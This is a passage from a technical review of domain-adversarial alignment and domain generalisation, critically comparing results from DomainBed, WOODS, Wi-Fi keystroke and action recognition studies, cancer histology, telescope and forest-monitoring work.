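| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point under any selection rule. Changing the rule had a larger effect, moving ordinary training's score by five points. Much of that change came from ColoredMNIST, where colour is a misleading shortcut. There, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is designed to learn features that suit the same linear classifier in every source environment, was level with ordinary training under source validation. Under the oracle, which uses test labels, IRM led by almost 12 points, 70.2% to 58.5%. A paper that tuned on test labels could have credited that lead to the method rather than the selection rule.

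The strength of the baseline mattered too. On four of the datasets, ordinary training beat the best published result by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network (ResNet-50, where most earlier work on two of the datasets used ResNet-18), stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. They add that other methods might also improve with these techniques, but when they applied them to the other eight methods, none clearly beat ordinary training.

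DANN's average combines gains on some datasets with losses on others. It beat ordinary training by 1.3 points on VLCS, a collection of four photograph datasets, and by 1.2 on pictures from wildlife cameras. It lost by 2.1 points on Office-Home and 2.8 on DomainNet, the two datasets with the most classes. The problem that Long and colleagues described, in which alignment matches samples of different classes, may explain part of these losses. It can't explain all of them, because class-conditional DANN, which aligns the sources class by class, lost almost as much on both datasets.

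All these networks were convolutional, so DomainBed says nothing about how the benefit depends on the backbone.

### WOODS and later results

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) applied much the same procedure to time series. Five of its ten datasets are real recordings with whole environments held out. Two contain brain recordings made during sleep, one split by recording machine and the other by age group. The other three contain brain recordings of imagined movements from three research groups, sign-language videos from different signers, and motion-sensor data from five devices.

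The comparison did not include DANN, CORAL or MMD. The closest methods tested were CAD and CondCAD, which use a contrastive adversarial loss to limit the environment information in the features. With settings chosen on source data, ordinary training averaged 66.4%, CAD 65.6% and CondCAD 66.1%. The best method, IB-ERM, averaged 67.6%. It has no domain classifier and limits the total information in the features.

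The margin was small even though there was room for a larger one. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues estimate that ordinary training lost 33 points on sign language because of the change of environment, and IB-ERM recovered four of them. On sleep recordings from a new age group, IB-ERM recovered about two of the five points lost.

Their synthetic datasets show how source validation can fail. In one, a signal's low frequency predicts the label 80% or 90% of the time in the source environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment, while its high frequency predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. Every method scored about 10% under source validation, because the models that did best on the sources relied on the low frequency. When test labels were used for model selection, IRM reached 58.8% and ordinary training 12.1%. But on the five real datasets, IRM averaged almost four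 points less than ordinary training, so success on the synthetic dataset was a poor predictor of success on real changes of environment.

Later work has found exceptions to DomainBed's result but has not overturned it for alignment. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues cite a benchmark by Ye and colleagues in which some methods beat ordinary training on particular types of shift. Teterwak and colleagues tested methods on CLIP and found that CLIPood clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning, but CORAL, an alignment method, did not.

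### The same movements in 960 conditions

Benchmarks like these measure how often alignment beats ordinary training, but they rarely identify what changed between the environments. In *PINSIGHT*, Kortz, Paar and colleagues (2026) controlled those changes while assessing the security threat that Wi-Fi signals around a phone could reveal the numbers someone types on it. Their dataset also provides one of the most careful measurements of how a change of environment affects a neural network.

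People never type the same number exactly the same way twice, so a fall in accuracy in a new room could come from the typing as well as the room. Kortz and colleagues replaced the person with a robotic arm carrying an artificial hand. When the robot repeated a number, the recorded signals were almost identical, whereas a person's varied widely.

The team recorded the robot in 16 rooms, with five router positions 15 cm apart, three angles of a metal reflector and four Wi-Fi channels. That gives $16\times5\times3\times4=960$ conditions. The robot typed 180 six-digit numbers in each, more than a million digits in total. A trial counted as a success if the correct number was among the network's 100 best guesses, out of a million possibilities.

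An earlier system, WiKI-Eve, used a one-dimensional convolutional network with gradient reversal. Its developers reported success rates above 75% in new rooms, with new people and on new phones. They credited the adversarial training, but had not compared their system with the same network trained without the domain classifier. Kortz and colleagues could not reconstruct WiKI-Eve from the published material, so they built a stronger version and made that comparison.

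Their network succeeded about 88% of the time in new rooms but only about 46% of the time at new router positions. DANN and a contrastive loss did about as well as training with no domain objective, and MMD did worst. Every version showed the same steep drop from new rooms to new router positions.

The 88% may be slightly too high, because the 16 tests cover only 13 different rooms. Three rooms appear twice, with the equipment in a different spot, so for six of the tests the training data included the same room. But repeated rooms can't account for most of the 88%, because success was above 75% in every room except a server room of three square metres, where it was about 60%.

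Kortz and colleagues also replaced the convolutional feature extractor with a transformer, trained from scratch on the same data. The two were about equally accurate in familiar conditions, but the transformer was clearly less accurate in unfamiliar ones. Like the convolutional network, it did worse in new positions than in new rooms. These results don't show whether alignment helps transformers less than it helps convolutional networks, because the team reports no transformer trained without a domain objective.

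### A changed background or a changed encoding

Kortz and colleagues explain the gap between rooms and positions by splitting the received signal into three parts:

$$H=H_{\text{direct}}+H_{\text{surroundings}}+H_{\text{hand}}.$$

The first part travels straight from the phone to the router, the second reflects off the surroundings, and the third scatters off the hand. Only the third carries information about the typing. Each path in this third part is a product of three factors, one for the journey to the hand, one for the scattering there, and one for the journey on to the router.

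A background change, such as a new room or moved furniture, alters only the surroundings term, while an encoding change alters the hand term. Moving the router causes an encoding change because it alters the signal's paths to and from the hand, and it also changes the background.

Suppose hand movement A raises the signal by 0.2 and movement B lowers it by 0.2. At a new router position, the hand's reflection might arrive with the opposite sign.

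| Setting | Background | Signal for A | Signal for B | A and B without the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.2 and −0.2 |
| New room | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | +0.2 and −0.2 |
| New router position | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | −0.2 and +0.2 |

A network that subtracts the background classifies every movement correctly in the new room but gets every one wrong at the new router position. The new position causes concept shift, as defined in the first section. If A and B are equally common, the features there are half +0.2 and half −0.2, as in the original setting, so no domain classifier could tell the two settings apart.

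Real encodings change in more complicated ways, and Kortz and colleagues measured how quickly they change as the router moves. They raised the hand by two centimetres at 1,800 points over the phone and mapped how strongly the signal reacted at each. They then moved the router and repeated the mapping. The correlation with the original map was 0.95 after one centimetre, 0.56 after five and 0.13 after fifteen. The training positions were fifteen centimetres apart, so even neighbouring positions had almost unrelated maps. Making the features from four such positions alike therefore gives little information about a fifth. The fifth is also not a mixture of the other four, so the bound for mixtures does not apply.

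The number of training examples of each kind of change may confound the comparison. The network was tested in a new room after training in 15 others, but at a new router position after training at only four others. However, it performed about as well with a new reflector angle, after training with only two others, as in a new room. It also performed better on a new Wi-Fi channel after training on three others than at a new position after training at four. The kind of change evidently matters, whatever the number of examples.

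An environment's description does not reliably show how difficult it will be for the network. Signals from two different offices were similar, but moving the router a few centimetres changed them greatly. After training on every condition with the router 1.5 metres from the phone, the network succeeded 30% of the time at two metres and 18% at three. On a second phone of the same model, it succeeded about 40% of the time.

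### Recognising actions with a few labels

In *Beyond Alignment*, Wang (2026) reports that several kinds of alignment made Wi-Fi action recognition worse. Wang trained an encoder on three environments from the MM-Fi dataset to predict body-pose features, then froze it. Wang then trained a linear classifier to recognise 27 actions in the fourth environment, using ten labelled samples of each. Because the classifier was trained on labels from the target environment, this is adaptation from a few labelled samples, not domain generalisation.

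The ordinary pipeline averaged 40.8% accuracy in the unseen environment. Conditional adversarial alignment, based on CDAN, lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and CORAL by 3.8. Subspace alignment, which rotates the main directions of variation in one environment onto those of another, lowered it by 8.3. Wang then built a different method step by step.

| Step | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
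| Ordinary pipeline | 40.8% | |
| Whitening, explained below | 49.4% | +8.6 |
| Fine-tuning the encoder on the target labels, then whitening again | 50.8% | +1.4 |
| Augmenting the source data | 51.3% | +0.5 |
| Averaging the predictions of five networks | 54.3% | +3.0 |
| Averaging nine networks of two types | 56.0% | +1.7 |

These figures are weaker evidence against alignment than they appear. Wang stopped the adversarial run early, apparently after testing a single environment. The paper's baseline is the average across four environments, 40.8%, but the ordinary pipeline scored 47.6% in that single environment, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

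The CORAL result has a different problem because the test involved no change of environment for CORAL to remove. The readout learned from labelled samples in the new environment and was tested on other samples from that environment. Wang also used CORAL as a fixed transformation of finished features, not as a loss during training. In the more usual test, for which alignment methods were designed, the readout learns only from source labels. When Wang ran this test, subspace alignment raised accuracy slightly, from 16.7% to 18.5%, while CORAL lowered it to 15.5%.

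The study has one author and uses four environments. Wang fixed the criteria for each of 13 configurations in advance, but designed later configurations using the scores of earlier ones in the same four environments. Wang also calculated the very small p-values as if 20 combinations of environment and random seed were independent, although they cover only four environments.

#### What the control on seen environments tests

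Wang argues that the pipeline fails because the encoder can't extrapolate to a new environment. In environments the encoder had seen, the readout scored 88.6% with ten labels per action. As a control, Wang held out one of the three seen environments, trained on the other two, and got 89.6%.

That control seems to test only the readout, because its features appear to come from the same encoder, which had already trained on all three environments. Testing the encoder would require training a new one on two environments and trying it on the third.

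The main results already contain a better test, because each environment is left out of training in turn. Scores on three of the environments were 90%, 88% and 90% when the encoder had trained on them, and 41%, 37% and 38% when it had not. These results support Wang's view that the encoder causes the problem, though MM-Fi used a different group of ten volunteers in each environment, so some of the drop may be due to the new people.

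However, the encoder had kept most of the information about the actions. In the remaining environment, a linear readout on the unseen environment's features reached 84.8% when it had more labels. The information was in a form that a readout with only 270 labels could not use well.

#### Why whitening can help

Whitening multiplies every feature vector $z$ by $S_w^{-1/2}$ before the readout, which changes how the readout uses its few labels. Here $S_w$ is the covariance of the source features within each action, averaged over the actions. Large entries on its diagonal correspond to features that vary a lot even when the action is the same, for example because people stand in different places.

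If the readout has weights $v$ for one class, its score is $v^\top S_w^{-1/2}z$. An identical readout on the original features would have weights $u=S_w^{-1/2}v$, which means that $v=S_w^{1/2}u$. The usual penalty on large weights then becomes

$$\lVert v\rVert^2=u^\top S_w\,u.$$

Suppose one feature has a within-action variance of 4, another has 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The penalty is $4u_1^2+0.25u_2^2$, so a given weight is penalised 16 times as heavily on the noisy feature as on the stable one. With few labels, this steers the readout towards features that were stable in the source environments. Wang's paper writes the penalty with $S_w$ in one place and with $S_w^{-1}$ in others. The inverse would penalise the noisy feature less than the stable one, which contradicts both the derivation and the paper's explanation. Even with $S_w$, the formula is only approximate for Wang's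 experiments, because the pipeline rescales each feature again before the readout.

Whitening assumes that the same features are noisy in the new environment, which isn't always true. On two other Wi-Fi datasets, Wang found that whitening lowered accuracy by 0.65 and 0.07 points. Averaging several networks raised accuracy on both, by 1.8 and 2.6 points.

Another of Wang's results is relevant to DomainBed's rules for choosing a model. Of the two types of network in the final method, one scored 45–59% in validation on the source environments and the other 31–35%, but the second did better in the unseen environment. Weighting the networks by their source accuracy scored 4.3 points lower than a plain average. This involves only two types of network on one dataset, but it shows that source validation can favour the wrong type.

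### Tissue and telescope images

Alignment can also be unreliable when unlabelled target data are available. In *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation*, Cheung, Savine and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to recognise cancer in microscope images of two organs, and used DANN to adapt it to unlabelled images of a third. They repeated the experiment after stain normalisation, which adjusts image colours to remove differences caused by how laboratories dye the tissue. Half the images show cancer, so guessing would score 50%.

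| Target organ | DANN | DANN with stain normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 95.6% | 66.6% |
| Colon | 78.5% | 83.4% |
| Breast | 49.2% | 81.3% |

Removing a known difference in the background fixed the failure on the breast images but lowered the score on the lung images by 29 points. Cheung and colleagues don't explain the drop. The experiment also lacks a network trained in the ordinary way on the same two organs. The nearest comparison, which averages the predictions of three networks each trained on one organ, scored between about 50% and 62%. DANN probably helped a good deal on lung images, but part of its lead could come from training on two organs at once. All the images come from one public collection, so results might differ on images from other hospitals.

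Ulivi, Mannucci and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid*, trained a small convolutional network on simulated images to find pairs of active galactic nuclei, the bright centres of galaxies whose black holes are consuming matter. They then applied it to real images from the Euclid space telescope. They report that DANN made the network's features for the two kinds of image similar but did not reduce the number of false detections on real images. They give no figures for this experiment.

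Different class proportions in the simulated and real images may explain the failure, though Ulivi and colleagues did not test this. Half of the simulated images contained a pair, but when the team inspected 5,993 real images by eye, they found only 91 clear or possible pairs (1.5%). By the argument in the section on theory, if the features were perfectly invariant, the error rates on simulated and real images would sum to at least 48 percentage points. The team could have brought the proportions closer by simulating fewer pairs or weighting them less in the domain loss.

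### Gains at unseen forest sites

Source-only alignment sometimes appears to work. Turkulainen, Alves de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in Deep Learning for Forest Health Monitoring*, classified trees in aerial images as healthy, infested by bark beetles, dead, or not spruce. They trained a small convolutional network with and without gradient reversal and tested it on sites in Finland absent from the training data. The accuracies below are calculated from the published recall and number of images for each class.

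| Held-out site | Images | Ordinary training | With gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koli | 874 | 53% | 80% |
| Ruokolahti | 1,407 | 74% | 84% |
| Paloheinä | 517 | 89% | 86% |

Alignment helped most where ordinary training did worst, and it lowered the score by about three points at the site where ordinary training already did well. At Koli, the ordinary network labelled roughly 250 images as infested and found 10 of the 21 that were. The adapted network labelled about 27 and found 12, so much of its advantage there came from fewer false alarms.

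The choice of environment labels may partly explain the success. The domain classifier predicted one of six combinations of season and weather, such as sunny spring or cloudy autumn, rather than the site, because Turkulainen and colleagues expected these to cause the largest visual differences. The same seasons recur across sites. Koli's images, for instance, date from May, June and September, and Paloheinä's from May, July and September. This favours source alignment, because training that removes the effects of season and light at the source sites should also remove much of the same variation at a new one. Light also resembles Kortz and colleagues' background changes, since a dead tree can still be recognised as dead on a cloudy day.

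The size of the gain is less certain. The baseline was a network with three convolutional layers, trained on fewer than 2,000 images, and DomainBed showed how much a stronger baseline can matter. Turkulainen and colleagues also tried 27 combinations of loss weights for the adapted network. If they chose among these by accuracy at the held-out sites, some of the gain came from using test labels, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 27-point gain at Koli. Comparing a pretrained ResNet-50 trained with and without gradient reversal, using the same augmentation, would show how much of the gain remains over a strong baseline.

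### More varied data and a few target labels

Training on more varied data may provide much of the benefit researchers seek from alignment. Kortz and colleagues suggest that DANN added nothing in new rooms because an ordinary network trained in 15 rooms had already learned to ignore the background. They did not test this by training the same network in fewer rooms. Wilson and colleagues' results on motion sensors are consistent with this explanation, since the benefit of adaptation nearly vanished as they added more people to the training data.

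More environments help only if the model can use them. Kortz and colleagues also tried a simple method that compares each new signal with stored examples. As they added rooms, its success rate fell from above 70% to below 50% in familiar rooms and stayed below 5% in an unfamiliar room.

The added data must also vary in the same way as the new environments. When the team trained their network at all five router positions, it succeeded more than half the time at almost every point between them, but not at other distances. Unrelated data can reduce accuracy. When Cheung and colleagues added CT scans of kidneys to the source images, DANN's accuracy on lung tissue fell from 95.6% to 87.0%.

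A model can learn from labels in the new environment about changes that no amount of source data reveals. In the reversed-signal example, one labelled recording of each movement is enough to show that the signs have swapped. Wang's results show how much labels can help on real data.

| Target labels per action | Total | Ordinary pipeline | Wang's full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.7% | not reported |
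| 10 | 270 | 40.8% | 56.0% |
| 20 | 540 | 51.1% | not reported |
| 40 | 1,080 | 62.4% | 81.2% |

The ordinary pipeline with 40 labels per action beat the full method with 10. A developer who can collect another 810 labels may therefore gain more from them than from adding nine networks and a whitening step, although using both works best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly note that the easiest way to classify cartoon images would be to label a small set of them.

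Labels would probably help less with recordings made on another day. MM-Fi has one recording of each action per volunteer, so each environment has only ten recordings of an action. Forty labelled samples of an action must therefore include several pieces of the same recording, and other pieces of those recordings were in the test set. A fairer test would take the labels from some volunteers and measure accuracy on the others. Labels also don't help every model, as Hakim and colleagues found with their convolutional intrusion detector.
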